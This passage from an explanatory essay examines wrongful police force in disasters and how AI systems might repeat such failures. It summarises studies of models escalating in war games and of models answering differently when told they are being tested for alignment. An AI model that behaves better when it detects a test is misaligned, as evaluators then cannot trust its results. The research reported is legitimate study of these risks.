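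In the model, a colleague's gunshot is very strong evidence, and it may push an officer over her threshold whatever she sees. But a case like this cannot prove that shooting is contagious, because all four officers had the same briefing, bad light and view of the wallet, and each might have fired alone. A group does create more chances for a first mistake. If each of the four people guarding the flooded road had an independent 10% chance of wrongly shooting, there would be a 34% chance that at least one did. If the others then followed, all four would be shooting at the man because of one person's error.

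### What simulators predict and what training changes

The percentages from simulators almost certainly overstate how often officers shoot in real life. If 28% of officers on ordinary trespass calls shot anyone who quickly produced a phone, American police would kill far more people than they do. Taylor chose a movement that is hard to read, and officers in a simulator expect something to happen. Guns are also much more common in these experiments than in most police work. In Milwaukee the suspect had one in half of the scenarios, and officers fired in 53% of them. Mistakes in a simulator also don't kill anyone. *Shoot or Don't Shoot? Tactical Gaze Control and Visual Attention Training* cites research that found Norwegian officers in real confrontations tended to hold fire until a threat had turned into an attack.

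Comparisons between groups are more trustworthy than the percentages themselves. The officers in Taylor's three groups used the same simulator and had the same expectation of trouble, so neither can explain why one group shot ten times as often as another. A false report probably also increases wrongful shootings on the street, but nobody can infer the size of the increase from the trial.

It is less clear that a simulator can identify the officers who would make mistakes on duty. James and colleagues point out that police forces around the world use simulators for training and that participants show strong physical stress responses. Both facts support the method, but neither shows that someone who shoots the wrong person in a simulator is more likely to do so on duty. The Milwaukee figures also suggest that screening officers would have limited effect, since the situation mattered more than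 the individual officer.

Training changes some parts of the decision more than others. In *Training with anxiety*, Nieuwenhuys and Oudejans (2011) had some of 27 officers practise against an opponent who shot back with soap cartridges. Afterwards, pressure no longer made these officers less accurate. But hitting the target is a different skill from choosing whether to shoot, and better aim does more harm when an officer has misjudged the threat. Training police cadets where to look improved their decisions in live-fire exercises. Li and Cui found that training made experienced officers' gaze more efficient and their responses faster, but had limited effects on whether their decisions were right.

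Practice can also teach the wrong expectation. In *Why Realistic Police Training Can Still Produce Predictable Decisions*, an article for police trainers, Hanson (2026) warns that officers who repeatedly practice scenarios with predictable outcomes may learn to anticipate a threat. A trainer could reduce this risk by including many calls on which nothing happens, though these are dull and use up expensive simulator time.

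Changing the information officers receive may do more than training them. *The Threat Before the Threat* (Hanson, 2026) urges trainers to teach officers to separate what someone reported, what they have seen and what they have concluded. On the flooded road, the report is that a caller heard shots near the pumping station. The observation is that three of seven people are carrying something long. The conclusion is that they are the gunmen, though so far nobody has seen a gun. This advice is sensible, but if a warning changes how an object looks, officers may not be able to undo its effect by thinking clearly. It would be safer to show the drone's picture to someone who has not heard the message and ask what the people are carrying.

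Taylor recommends tactics that give officers more time, where the situation allows. An officer behind a wall or a vehicle does not have to beat a gunman's 360 milliseconds, so she can wait for more evidence before she fires. In the invented example, raising the thresholds from 3 to 5 would cut her chance of shooting the man with the phone from 23% to about 12%, but she would have to wait roughly twice as long.

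## How force goes wrong in disasters and civil disorder

The officers in Taylor's simulator had a few seconds to judge one man, and they apparently wanted to judge him correctly. In a real disaster, wrongful force may begin days before anyone aims a gun, when a mayor repeats a rumour or a captain reads out an order, and some of it is deliberate. A machine that is better than an officer at telling a rifle from an oar would prevent some honest mistakes, but it would not help much if its owner had instructed it to shoot looters.

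New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina is an unusually well-documented case, because two congressional committees, federal prosecutors and several newsrooms investigated what happened there.

### The rumours

The hurricane struck on Monday 29 August 2005, and the levees broke. According to *A Failure of Initiative* (2006), the report of a House of Representatives committee, the water flooded police headquarters and the district stations, and the emergency call centre stopped working. The police radio system crashed too. *Public Safety and Security*, a chapter of a Senate committee's report on the storm, records that at least 147 of the force's 1,668 sworn officers did not report for duty.

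Some of the disorder was real. People looted shops, mainly around Canal Street, and state police told the House committee that the worst of it had ended by Tuesday. Some looters took food and water, while others took televisions. Police officers also broke into shops for supplies. That Tuesday, somebody shot a police officer, Kevin Thomas, in the head.

The stories that spread around the world were much worse than what was later confirmed. Mayor Ray Nagin told Oprah Winfrey that hundreds of armed gang members were raping and murdering people in the Superdome, the stadium where tens of thousands had taken shelter. Eddie Compass, the police superintendent, said that babies were being raped there. The Senate committee could confirm only one attempted violent crime in the building. Six people died there, none as a result of crime, and guards found about 50 weapons when they searched 25,000 to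 30,000 people at the entrance.

These counts may be too low. A police captain, Jeff Winn, reported seeing a body with puncture wounds, and muzzle flashes at the city's convention centre, the other large shelter. He pointed out that victims had few police to report crimes to and that witnesses had since scattered. The investigators showed that the most famous stories were false or unsupported, but not that the shelters were safe.

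Two National Guardsmen told a local reporter that a freezer at the convention centre held 30 or 40 bodies, including a seven-year-old with her throat cut, and he printed this without looking inside. According to *Myth-Making in New Orleans* (Thevenot, 2006), the Guard later found that the soldiers had heard the story in the food line at a casino that police and troops were using as a base. No soldier had seen the bodies, and searchers eventually recovered four bodies from the whole building. Warren Riley, then second-in-command of the police, said such numbers grow because several people each report the same bodies, so six can become 18.

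Counting repeated rumors as independent reports can make an unlikely threat look probable. Suppose the odds that an armed gang controls a particular shelter are 1 to 100, and that a report of a gang is three times as likely if there is one as if there isn't. A single report raises the odds to 3 to 100, or a probability of about 3%. Five independent reports each multiply the odds by 3, which raises the probability to about 71%. But if five people are repeating one rumor they heard in the same food line, the probability is still about 3%. Neither a commander listening to the radio nor a program counting messages can tell these situations apart without knowing where each report came from.

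Sometimes the only way to disprove a rumor was to check in person. When Thevenot's newspaper heard that there were up to 300 bodies in a school, two reporters paddled there in a canoe and found none.

### What the rumours did to the rescue

On 30 August, Riley told Mayor Nagin that he had heard an officer on the radio calling for more ammunition. *After Katrina, New Orleans Cops Were Told They Could Shoot Looters* (Shankman, Jennings and colleagues, 2010) reports Nagin's communications chief's recollection that the mayor responded by telling Riley to stop search and rescue and bring the police back to control the streets. The call turned out not to have come from the New Orleans police.

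Outside help stayed away or left for the same reason. The Louisiana governor's chief of staff reported that 1,000 employees of the Federal Emergency Management Agency had turned back on 31 August over fears for their safety. One of the agency's response teams and a medical team left the Superdome, and some search crews suspended their work. Lorry drivers bringing food and water would not enter without a military escort, and escorting them took troops away from relief work.

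On 1 September CNN repeatedly reported that the evacuation of the Superdome had stopped because somebody had shot at a helicopter. Nobody ever found a bullet hole in a helicopter. State and local officials later said that much of the reported shooting came from trapped people firing into the air to attract rescuers. If so, these people were unintentionally keeping rescuers away. The microphones that the United States recommends for locating gunfire would have correctly detected and located these shots, but rescuers would still have misunderstood why people were firing.

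A false alarm in a disaster can kill people even if no one shoots a resident, because it can divert rescuers who would have saved them. Nobody has established how many people died this way in New Orleans. If tests of armed machines counted only wrongful shootings, they would leave out these deaths.

### Reported orders to shoot looters

After hearing that Thomas had been shot, Nagin said the city needed martial law, and he soon repeated this on the radio. Louisiana's constitution has no provision for martial law. Yet a police captain, James Scott, told a few dozen officers at a morning roll call, "We have authority by martial law to shoot looters." One of his officers filmed him. Scott's lawyer told Shankman and colleagues that the full recording put the remark in a different context, but would not say what else was on it.

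Another captain, Harry Mendoza, told federal prosecutors that Riley had ordered him to "take the city back and shoot looters". Lieutenant Mike Cahn and three other current or former officers, who would not give their names, remembered it similarly. Riley categorically denied it and said he might have talked about taking control of the city. He also questioned the credibility of Mendoza, whom he had fired in 2006 and who later got his job back. A former officer, Kevin Diel, recalled a pep talk by Riley, possibly on a different day, about not letting looters take the city. Diel did not remember Riley telling anyone to shoot, but he remembered officers wondering aloud afterwards whether Riley had meant that.

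Even if Riley's account is accurate, the instruction was dangerously vague. Samuel Walker, a criminologist who writes about policing, said that telling officers to take back a city without specific guidelines was an invitation to disaster.

There is little evidence that these words caused any particular shooting. Police shot 11 civilians in the days after the storm, and only one, Henry Glover, was allegedly stealing at the time. As of August 2010, no officer implicated in a shooting had offered the order as an explanation. The lawyer for the officer who shot Glover said his client had never heard the order. Before the shooting, the officer had spent the night guarding the man accused of shooting Thomas and had then watched a shopping centre burn.

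Mendoza and Cahn said they thought the order so absurd that they refused to pass it on. If their account is right, an unlawful order had to pass through a chain of people, and some of them stopped it. A commander who lowers the firing threshold on a fleet of drones doesn't need the cooperation of people like them.

### The Danziger Bridge

On Sunday 4 September police heard a radio call that officers on the I-10 road bridge had come under fire. A group of them drove to the nearby Danziger Bridge in a rental truck. On its east side they found the Bartholomew family, a nephew and a family friend, all unarmed, who were walking to look for food and medicine.

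The officers opened fire with assault rifles and a shotgun. They killed the friend, James Brissette, who was 17, and wounded Leonard and Susan Bartholomew, their teenage daughter and their nephew, Jose Holmes. Susan Bartholomew lost her right arm. The officers also fired at the couple's 14-year-old son, who escaped unhurt. The Justice Department's *Five New Orleans Police Officers Sentenced* (2012) describes a second shooting several minutes later. Two brothers, Lance and Ronald Madison, had run away when the firing started, and officers followed them to the west side of the bridge. There Robert Faulcon shot Ronald Madison in the back with a shotgun as Madison ran. Madison, who was 40 and had severe mental and physical disabilities, died near the foot of the bridge.

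Defence lawyers said the officers had believed that these people were shooting at them. That is believable for the first few seconds, because dispatch priming had a strong effect in Taylor's simulator and these officers had heard rumours of armed gangs for days. But Michael Hunter, the officer who drove the truck, described much more than a misperception. According to the Justice Department's *Former NOPD Officer Sentenced in Connection with Shootings on Danziger Bridge*, Hunter admitted that he had seen no weapons and had fired at people who were running away. He said that a sergeant had leaned over a concrete barrier and fired an assault rifle in a sweeping motion at people already lying wounded on the ground. He also said that Madison's hands had been in view and that Faulcon had given no warning.

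Hunter had pleaded guilty and was cooperating, so he had a reason to tell prosecutors what they wanted to hear. But other officers also testified that the shooting was unjustified, and the men he accused eventually pleaded guilty too. A false report can make a harmless person look armed for a moment, but it does not explain why police kept firing at wounded people or shot a fleeing man in the back minutes later.

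The Danziger Bridge case involved crime as well as error. The officers then spent years trying to make the shootings look justified. They arrested Lance Madison on eight counts of attempting to kill police officers, and he spent about three weeks in jail. Sergeant Arthur Kaufman, who supervised the investigation, brought a gun from home and claimed to have found it at the bridge. He also invented two eyewitnesses. Before giving recorded statements, the officers met in a gutted police building to rehearse their stories.

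In 2012 a judge sentenced the four convicted gunmen to between 38 and 65 years in prison, and Kaufman to six. The same judge later threw out the convictions because senior federal prosecutors had been posting anonymous comments online about this and other cases. This misconduct cast no doubt on who had shot whom. In April 2016 all five men pleaded guilty. The ABA Journal's *5 ex-police officers admit guilt, get greatly reduced sentences* lists the new terms. Faulcon's sentence fell from 65 years to 12, Kenneth Bowen's and Robert Gisevius's from 40 to 10, Anthony Villavaso's from 38 to seven, and Kaufman's from six to three. Hunter, who had confessed six years earlier, got eight years, one more than Villavaso. The survivors and the victims' families consented to the deal, as Childress (2016) reported in *Five Officers Plead Guilty in Post-Katrina Shootings*.

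The cover-up also makes it hard to say how much wrongful force in disasters is honest error, and any percentage would be a guess. Kaufman's official report concluded that the shooting was justified. If the cover-up had succeeded, the Danziger Bridge would now be on record as a case of police returning fire, and some other shootings that look like reasonable mistakes may be crimes that nobody uncovered. Court records, on the other hand, overrepresent crimes because prosecutors seldom bring honest mistakes to trial.

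### Disaster myths

People believed the rumours in New Orleans partly because they already expected such things to happen in a disaster. In sociology, a disaster myth is a widely held but mostly false belief about how people behave in disasters, such as that they panic or loot en masse. *Metaphors Matter* (Tierney, Bevc and Kuligowski, 2006) traces the research on these beliefs to the early Cold War, when American agencies wanted to know whether the public would panic after a nuclear attack. Researchers studied floods, tornadoes and similar events as the nearest substitute. By the 1960s they had found that survivors mostly help one another, do much of the searching and rescuing themselves, and break the law less than usual. Two pioneers of the field, E. L. Quarantelli and Russell Dynes, publicised these findings in a 1972 magazine article, "When Disaster Strikes (It Isn't Much Like What You've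 Heard and Read About)".

The myths survive because ordinary experience rarely contradicts them. When journalists report that the National Guard has arrived to prevent looting and nobody loots, the Guard gets the credit. Believing the myths also leads some people to ignore evacuation warnings and stay at home with a gun to protect their property, and others to mistake a returning homeowner, or a neighbour checking on somebody, for a thief. A camera alone cannot prevent that mistake, because a man carrying a television out of a wrecked house looks the same whether or not he owns it.

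Race affects who gets the benefit of the doubt. After Katrina, widely circulated news photographs had captions that described Black people as "looting" goods and white people as "finding" them, though both were doing the same thing. Software trained on such captions could learn the same distinction.

Looting is much more common in riots than in disasters. Tierney and colleagues describe rioters who loot openly and in groups, sometimes in front of the police, because the people around them approve. Looters in a disaster tend to act secretly and in small numbers, and their neighbours condemn them. An officer or a program that has learned from riots will therefore identify far too many people as looters in a flood. Rioters also stop looting to meet friends or go home for meals, so someone who stole an hour ago may be harmless now.

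Looting does sometimes follow disasters, as it did on the Caribbean island of St Croix after Hurricane Hugo in 1989. Quarantelli found that the storm had destroyed most of the buildings and crippled the government, and that the survivors did not know when help would come. The island already had a lot of crime and sharp inequality. New Orleans in 2005 shared several of these conditions. Writing within months of Hurricane Katrina, Tierney and colleagues acknowledged that nobody had solid data on how common looting had been, but Thevenot saw widespread looting himself. The looting in New Orleans was real, unlike the mythical mass murder and rape, but neither the UN principles nor American law allowed anyone to shoot people for looting.

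### Whether it is officials who panic

Some sociologists respond to the panic myth by examining people in power instead of the public. In *Elites and Panic*, Clarke and Chess (2008) propose that elites can fear panic among the public, cause it, or panic themselves. They illustrate this with examples, including their own research on the 2001 anthrax attacks in the United States, and call the argument "evocative, not definitive".

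Nagin's decision to pull police off rescue work looks like a good example, as does Governor Kathleen Blanco's warning that National Guard troops back from Iraq had their rifles "locked and loaded". But panic may be the wrong word for some of this. Michael Perlstein, a colleague of Thevenot's, said the mayor was hearing from fairly credible sources, but their stories had already passed through four or five people and grown each time. A calm mayor with the same information might also have sent the police back to the streets.

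The choice of word matters for automation. If officials panicked, software could steady them because it feels no fear. But if they reasoned sensibly from false reports, software given the same reports would reach the same conclusion sooner. Officials in New Orleans probably did both, since Nagin's communications chief said he was furious when he learned of Thomas's shooting.

Soldiers who expect violence do not always shoot. A thousand National Guard military police stormed the convention centre after being told to expect something close to a battle. They found hungry, exhausted people who offered no resistance, and they noticed that they were not in a battle. The operation ended with searches and a wait for buses.

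### Koreans after the Kanto earthquake, 1923

A much larger atrocity followed the earthquake that destroyed much of Tokyo and Yokohama on 1 September 1923. The shaking and fires killed about 105,000 people. Within hours, survivors told each other that Koreans, whose country Japan had annexed in 1910, were setting fires, poisoning wells and preparing an uprising. Police helped spread these rumours, and the Home Ministry sent prefectural governors a telegram that presented Korean arson as fact. The government also imposed martial law. Over the next several days, vigilantes, soldiers and police killed large numbers of Koreans, along with several hundred Chinese and some Japanese. The government of the time admitted to a few hundred Korean deaths, while other estimates exceed 6,000. A later study for Japan's disaster management council estimated that the killings accounted for between one and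 several per cent of all deaths in the earthquake, or at least about 1,000 people.

Vigilantes at roadblocks made strangers say phrases that Korean speakers tended to pronounce differently, such as the Japanese for "fifteen yen fifty sen". The vigilantes killed some Japanese whose regional accents made them fail. In engineering terms, the test was a crude classifier with a high rate of false alarms. Making a classifier more accurate is useful only if the category it detects is related to the danger. Software could now identify Korean speakers far more accurately, which would have saved the Japanese victims. But it would not have protected the Koreans, who were just as innocent, and it might have found more of them.

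The killers also had time to think. Someone guarding a roadblock has minutes to ask questions, and the massacres went on for days. Some officials used that time to protect people. The police chief in Tsurumi, near Yokohama, sheltered about 300 people, most of them Koreans, and turned away the crowd that came for them.

### Los Angeles, 1992

Police can also fail by using too little force, especially in a riot. On 29 April 1992 a jury acquitted four Los Angeles police officers over the videotaped beating of Rodney King, a Black motorist. When a crowd began attacking passers-by at one intersection, the police withdrew. Rioters then dragged a lorry driver, Reginald Denny, from his cab and nearly killed him. Schnaubelt (1997) writes in *Lessons in Command and Control from the Los Angeles Riots* that a massive police effort at the start might have prevented the riots, in which at least 54 people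 died. In threat-detection terms this was a miss, although the police had seen the threat and lacked a plan for dealing with it.

Law officers killed ten men during the five days of unrest in Los Angeles. Each shooter said he was under attack, the Los Angeles Times (1992) reported, and friends and relatives questioned the police accounts of three deaths at one housing project. Unlike in New Orleans, there were certainly armed attackers on the streets, which makes the shooters' claims more plausible but also harder to check.

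The best-known military mistake of the riots came from a misunderstood request, not from a failure to recognise a threat. Two police officers from Compton, a city just south of Los Angeles, went to a domestic dispute with a group of Marines. Somebody inside the house fired two rounds of birdshot through the door and hit the officers. One of them shouted "Cover me!", meaning that the Marines should point their weapons at the house and be ready to respond. Marines learn that this means suppressing the enemy with gunfire, and they fired more than 200 bullets into the house.

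*1992* (Daly, 2020) reports that these Marines had received their riot training only the day before they entered the city. A former Marine told Daly that this was no great problem, because Marines learn to follow instructions immediately. But that habit caused the mistake in Compton, and a robot programmed with the Marine Corps definition of "cover me" would have made the same mistake with even less hesitation.

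Automation might still have helped at an earlier stage. To connect police radios to a military machine, engineers would have to define each command, and somebody might then notice that the police and the military use the same words for different things. But this depends on planning, and there had been very little. State emergency officials had assured the National Guard that it would not be needed on the streets, and the Guard had moved its ammunition to a camp about 250 miles north of the city. Its commander correctly told the police that 2,000 troops would take about seven hours to assemble, but they needed about 17 hours to be ready for deployment. Planners had pictured protests like those of the Vietnam era, so the waiting troops practised crowd-control formations that they almost never used.

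One shortage is directly relevant to the proposal to fit weapons with locks. The Guard had simple, reliable metal plates that stopped an M-16 rifle from firing on full automatic, but Schnaubelt says most armouries did not have them in quantity.

### What a machine would change

Of these events, only the first seconds on the Danziger Bridge resemble the decision that psychologists study in simulators, and only if the officers' account of what they believed is true. Better weapon recognition would have mattered most there. It might have prevented everything that followed, or made no difference to officers who fired without seeing a gun.

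Other machines could have helped later on the bridge. A weapon lock that detected when people were lying wounded or running away would have blocked the worst of the shooting, provided the officers could not override it. A recording held outside the police department would have made Kaufman's planted gun nearly useless. Neither device has to decide whom to shoot. With a fully autonomous weapon, there might have been no cover-up, but prosecutors might also have found nobody to convict for the killings, which is the responsibility gap that Human Rights Watch fears.

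Automation looks most dangerous in cases where the people giving the instructions were at fault, because there would be no one like Mendoza or Cahn to intervene between the order and the shot.

| Cause of wrongful force | Example | What automation could do |
|---|---|---|
| Mistaking a harmless person for a gunman | Possibly the first shots on the Danziger Bridge | Remove some cases, if the machine sees better and does not lean on the same false report |
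| Firing on people who are wounded or fleeing | The later shots on the bridge | Remove many cases with a lock, unless officers can override it |
| Falsifying the evidence | Kaufman's planted gun | Remove much of it with recordings that the police do not control |
| A command with two meanings | "Cover me" in Compton | Remove it if the agencies agree on definitions beforehand; otherwise leave it or worsen it |
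| Poor preparation | Flooded police stations; ammunition 250 miles away | Leave it, and add equipment that also needs power, radio links and maintenance |
| False reports | Mass murder in the Superdome | Leave them, or worsen them by counting repetitions as confirmation |
| Vague or unlawful orders | "Take the city back" | Worsen them, unless the machine can refuse and its owner cannot change the rules |
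| Treating a whole group as the threat | Koreans in 1923 | Worsen it, by finding more members of the group |

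## How AI systems fail under the same conditions

To prevent the first shots on the Danziger Bridge, a machine would have had to recognise, in a fast and confused scene, that nobody on the walkway was holding a gun. Researchers have begun testing AI models on similar footage, and the results so far are poor.

### Seeing and hearing

*EgoPolice* (Gonzalez Saez-Diez, Chung and colleagues, 2026) tested AI models on video from American officers' body cameras. Students had labelled clips from 185 hours of footage for actions such as an officer running, handcuffing someone or drawing a gun. Princeton Engineering's *AI tools can miss the mark on police bodycam footage* reports that the most accurate of the 12 models were right about one-minute clips roughly 77% of the time, and the least accurate 11%. Even the best had trouble with the label "Weapon Out". Princeton Engineering's description suggests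 that this label mainly covers officers' own guns. If so, a pistol in a stranger's hand across the road would presumably be even harder to recognise.

The models that Princeton Engineering names date from 2025 or earlier. *From Weapons to Events* (Mustafa and Husain, 2026) tested newer ones on 27 recordings from 16 British police forces. It compared four "pipelines", chains of software that turn a recording into a list of events and a transcript. Mustafa and Husain built the best one themselves. Of the events it reported, 13.6% lacked adequate support in the footage, and it attributed 27.7% of utterances to the wrong kind of speaker, such as an officer instead of a member of the public. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did slightly worse on both measures. For the weakest pipeline, the figures were 29.5% and nearly half.

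Misattribution could matter a great deal on the flooded road. If an officer shouts "I'll shoot" and the software assigns the words to the frightened resident in front of her, it could treat him as someone who has just threatened to kill.

Every pipeline Mustafa and Husain tested did worse in noise. They scored event detection from 0 to 100, penalising both missed and wrongly reported events. Their own pipeline scored 63 overall but only 50 on recordings dominated by shouting or crowd noise, where the others scored between 38 and 45. There were only three such recordings, so the size of the drop is uncertain, though a drop is unsurprising.

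These figures could make the models look worse or better than they are. News outlets had published most of the recordings, often because something serious or disputed had happened, so the footage is not typical of police work. "Unsupported" also includes events that the footage partly supported or left uncertain. On the other hand, the models may have been trained on the same footage or on news stories about it. Neither study asked officers to label the same clips at the speed of a real encounter, so the tests show that the models are unreliable but not that they are less reliable than a person.

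### Judging an ambiguous call

Someone has to decide how urgent an emergency call is before anyone reaches the scene. Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 11 language models on this decision in *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch*. They wrote 15 pairs of emergency calls, with the two calls in each pair identical except for one detail, such as whether the suspect wore a turban, was a woman or was a Black man. The models rated each call on a five-level scale, from no police response to the most urgent. Repeating the calls in English and Mandarin Chinese produced 19,800 ratings.

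When the caller described violence in progress, such as a stabbing or a hostage-taking, the demographic detail changed the average rating by only 0.015 of a level. When the threat was ambiguous, such as a man loitering near a monument, it changed the rating by 0.207 of a level, equivalent to moving one call in five up or down by a whole level. The researchers seem to have grouped the calls into clear and ambiguous after seeing the results, which probably exaggerates the contrast. But the grouping makes sense, because all six clear calls describe an attack in progress.

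People, like models, seem to fall back on other cues when the facts don't settle the matter. In the Milwaukee simulator study, *Modeling police officers' deadly force decisions in an immersive shooting simulator*, race affected mistaken shootings only when the suspect was not antagonistic. Guey and colleagues also cite an analysis of 515,155 police calls in which people correctly classified 93% of incidents in progress and 83% of the rest.

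The models' bias sometimes ran against stereotype. Signs that a man was Muslim made most models treat an abandoned bag in a subway station as more urgent, but in the monument call, similar signs made a few models treat him as less urgent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 lowered its rating by two full levels in Mandarin. Describing a man who followed the caller home as Black also lowered the average rating. Developers may have trained the models so hard against one prejudice that the models overcorrect. If the man is dangerous, that error is a miss, and the caller bears the harm. Gender shifted ratings about twice as much in Mandarin as in English, while race shifted them more in English, so a police force that tested its software only in English would have overlooked some of the bias.

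Earlier tests measured racial associations rather than decisions. In one example from *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024), a model had to put "black" or "white" beside each word in a list. It put "black" beside every weapon and beside "wallet". Yet *Examining Gender and Racial Bias in Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) found that four models interpreted images of ambiguous, possibly criminal scenes the same way whether the person was Black or white, although some bias appeared when the models wrote stories about the pictures. Associations did not predict decisions among the Spokane officers either. To find out whether software will flag the wrong people, a developer has to test its decisions about whom to flag.

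Models can also give bad advice without any bias. *Evaluating LLMs for Police Decision-Making* (Lee, Kim and Kim, 2026) tested GPT-4, Gemini and Claude on 75 questions based on Korean police manuals. The models' answers scored between 2.7 and 3.1 out of 5 overall, compared with 3.9 for the manuals. On emergency calls, the models scored only 2.4. Only three questions concerned emergency calls, and GPT-4 is now an old model, so this is weak evidence about current systems.

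### Escalation in simulated crises

Most research on how language models weigh the use of force comes from war games. A crisis between nuclear powers is very different from a case involving seven people on a road, but the games show how easily a model's choices change.

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) tested five language models by having copies of each run eight imaginary countries for 14 simulated days. Each day, every country chose from 27 kinds of action, ranging from diplomatic visits to nuclear strikes. All five models showed some escalation, most of them even when the game began peacefully, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

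The result depended heavily on the instructions. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated the peaceful version with one small model. Telling it to write down ways of de-escalating before it acted reduced the average escalation score by 57%. Lowering its temperature, which controls how random its output is, reduced the score by 48%. Giving it a short summary of research on escalation reduced it by only 8%.

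Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature. One small model is weak evidence for that conclusion, especially as they did not measure whether the calmer countries achieved any of their aims. A patrol that never fired would also score well on escalation, even if it failed at its task. The instructions added to calm the model came to fewer than 50 words in a prompt of about 1,800. If that is enough to calm a model, a frightened commander could probably provoke one with an instruction just as short.

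Deadlines made GPT-5.2 far more aggressive in simulated nuclear crises. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) pitted GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash against each other in 21 games. On the game's escalation scale, 450 marks the first use of nuclear weapons on the battlefield and 1,000 is all-out nuclear war. GPT-5.2's median peak was 175 in games without a deadline and 900 in games with one. No model ever chose a concession, even when losing.

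GPT-5.2's behavior under a deadline only loosely resembles that of a rushed officer who shoots sooner, on less evidence. The model had no less time to work out each move than in the open-ended games, but a loss at the deadline would be final. The deadline games also had different scenarios from the open-ended ones, which may explain part of the difference in behavior.

Wording can affect AI models' decisions even when the odds are identical. An earlier experiment, reported in *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk* (Payne, 2025), gave five models choices with the same average payoff, described as either a possible gain or a possible loss. In a border dispute, the models chose to match the opponent's force rather than negotiate about 75% of the time when the text described losses, and 32% when it described gains. People also take more risks to avoid a loss. Payne concludes that framing has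 a stronger effect in military scenes than in civilian ones, although the largest effect in the data came from a sports final. On the flooded road, "don't lose the hospital" and "keep the hospital safe" describe the same task, but software might respond to them differently.

AI models are not consistently more or less cautious than human players. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) had 214 national security experts play out a crisis near Taiwan and gave the same crisis to three GPT models. The models and the experts chose about half of the 21 available actions at similar rates. All three models were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but two were also more likely to let an AI weapon do the targeting. Telling a model that its players were pacifists or "aggressive sociopaths" made no significant difference, which is worrying for anyone who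 wants to use software to predict what a particular person will do.

*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik et al., 2026) compared six newer models with students in four crises. The models picked the same action as the students 25% to 54% of the time in the first round, but only 16% to 33% in the second, when the players had to respond to what had already happened. Agreement was highest for a wildfire, though that game had just one round and involved relief work more than force. Agreement rates don't show whether the models or the students chose better, because students can also be wrong.

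Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models to rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. Half of the prompts began with the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values." The added sentence lowered the average answer from 20.7 to 7.3, and every model became less willing. The chance of success had the largest influence on 17 of the models without the sentence, while civilian casualties had the largest influence on 12 with it.

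Chupilkin does not claim that the models were being deceptive. But a police force would normally test a weapon before buying it, and the software might hold fire more readily when there are signs of a test than it would on the road. Officers may also behave better when researchers are watching, but a department can compare their test results with years of real shifts.

### When attackers are rare

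Suppose engineers solved all these problems and improved the hypothetical detector described earlier so that it caught 95% of attackers and wrongly flagged only 1% of harmless people. In the flooded town, with 10 attackers among 10,000 people, it would flag an average of 9.5 attackers and about 100 harmless people, so only about 9% of its alarms would be real.

Catching every attacker would barely help, because only 10 of the 110 alarms would be correct. The system has to raise fewer false alarms. For nine in ten alarms to be real, it could raise only about one false alarm alongside the 9.5 correct ones, which means wrongly flagging about one harmless person in 9,500 instead of one in 100.

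It would also be hard to prove that a detector was that good. If a test produces no false alarms, we can be 95% confident that the true rate is below roughly three divided by the number of people tested. To show with that confidence that the rate is below one in 9,500, the maker would have to test the detector on about 28,500 harmless people, in conditions like those of the disaster, without a false alarm. The same difficulty arises in schools, where hardly any pupils carry guns. In 2025, a detection system at Kenwood High School in Maryland flagged a crisp packet as a possible gun.

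An easier solution is to check each alarm with a second detector. Before any alarm, the odds that a given person is an attacker are 1 to 999. An alarm is 95 times as likely for an attacker as for a harmless person, so it raises the odds to 95 to 999. If a second detector of the same quality also raises an alarm, and its mistakes are independent of the first one's, the odds rise to about 9 to 1. About nine in ten of these double alarms would then be real, and a single detector would have to be almost perfect to match that. However, the two detectors together would catch about 90% of attackers instead of 95%. These figures depend on the mistakes being independent, which is unlikely when two programs analyze the same blurred heat image.

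### How sure is sure enough

Even a correct probability does not settle whether to use force. That also depends on what each mistake would cost. Let p be the probability that the person is a threat. Let B be the harm that force would prevent if he is one, and C the harm it would do if he isn't. Force then prevents an expected harm of pB and causes an expected harm of (1 − p)C. It does more good than harm when

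pB > (1 − p)C, or p > C / (B + C)

If a wrong shot would kill one harmless person and an attacker would kill one victim, p, the probability that the target is an attacker, must exceed 50%. If the attacker would kill nine, p need only exceed 10%. If pepper gel does a twentieth as much harm as a death, the threshold against an attacker who would kill one person is about 5%. The rule would then have the machine spray everyone it flagged, even if only 9% of its alarms were right. If that seems unacceptable, the value of C, the harm done by wrongly using force, is probably too low for a road with deep water on both sides.

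B has to be the extra harm that force prevents compared with the best alternative. If taking cover and shouting a warning would save eight of the nine victims, shooting prevents only one more death, and the threshold returns to 50%. This brings the rule closer to the legal principle of last resort. Under police law, harm to the attacker also counts, and it should be subtracted from B.

Still, the rule can't replace the law. With nine potential victims, it would allow an officer to shoot someone who was almost 90% likely to be harmless. The UN principles require that the person she shoots pose an imminent threat, and a suspicion doesn't meet that requirement just because many lives are at stake. It seems better to treat the rule's threshold as a minimum that must be met before using force but doesn't justify force by itself.

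The rule also needs calibrated probabilities. A model is calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the cases to which it assigns a 70% probability turn out to be true. This is achievable for some police work. Abrams and Choi trained a language model to recognise illegal police stops from officers' written accounts, using 41,332 stops that lawyers had already assessed. It was right more than 90% of the time overall, and 95% of the time on the 85% of cases about which it was most confident. If the overall figure was exactly 90%, it was right in only about 62% of the remaining cases. Low confidence was therefore a useful sign that the model was more likely to be wrong. But the model was reading finished reports, and there is no similarly large set of assessed encounters on flooded roads to train on.

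Calibration can also fail when software moves from a battlefield to a flooded town, where attackers are much rarer. If half the people on the battlefield were fighters, an engineer could accurately label the detector's alarms "99% confident". In the town, the same alarms would be right only 9% of the time, but unless somebody corrected the label, they would still pass the 95% threshold imagined earlier for Arkin's governor.

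Human thresholds have their own faults. Correll, Park and colleagues found in *Across the Thin Blue Line* that members of the public set a lower threshold for shooting Black people in the button task, as though mistakenly shooting them would be less serious. Software has the advantage that it can apply the same threshold to everyone, but it still treats people unequally if its estimate of p rises when a man wears a turban.

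### False reports, strange scenes and tricks

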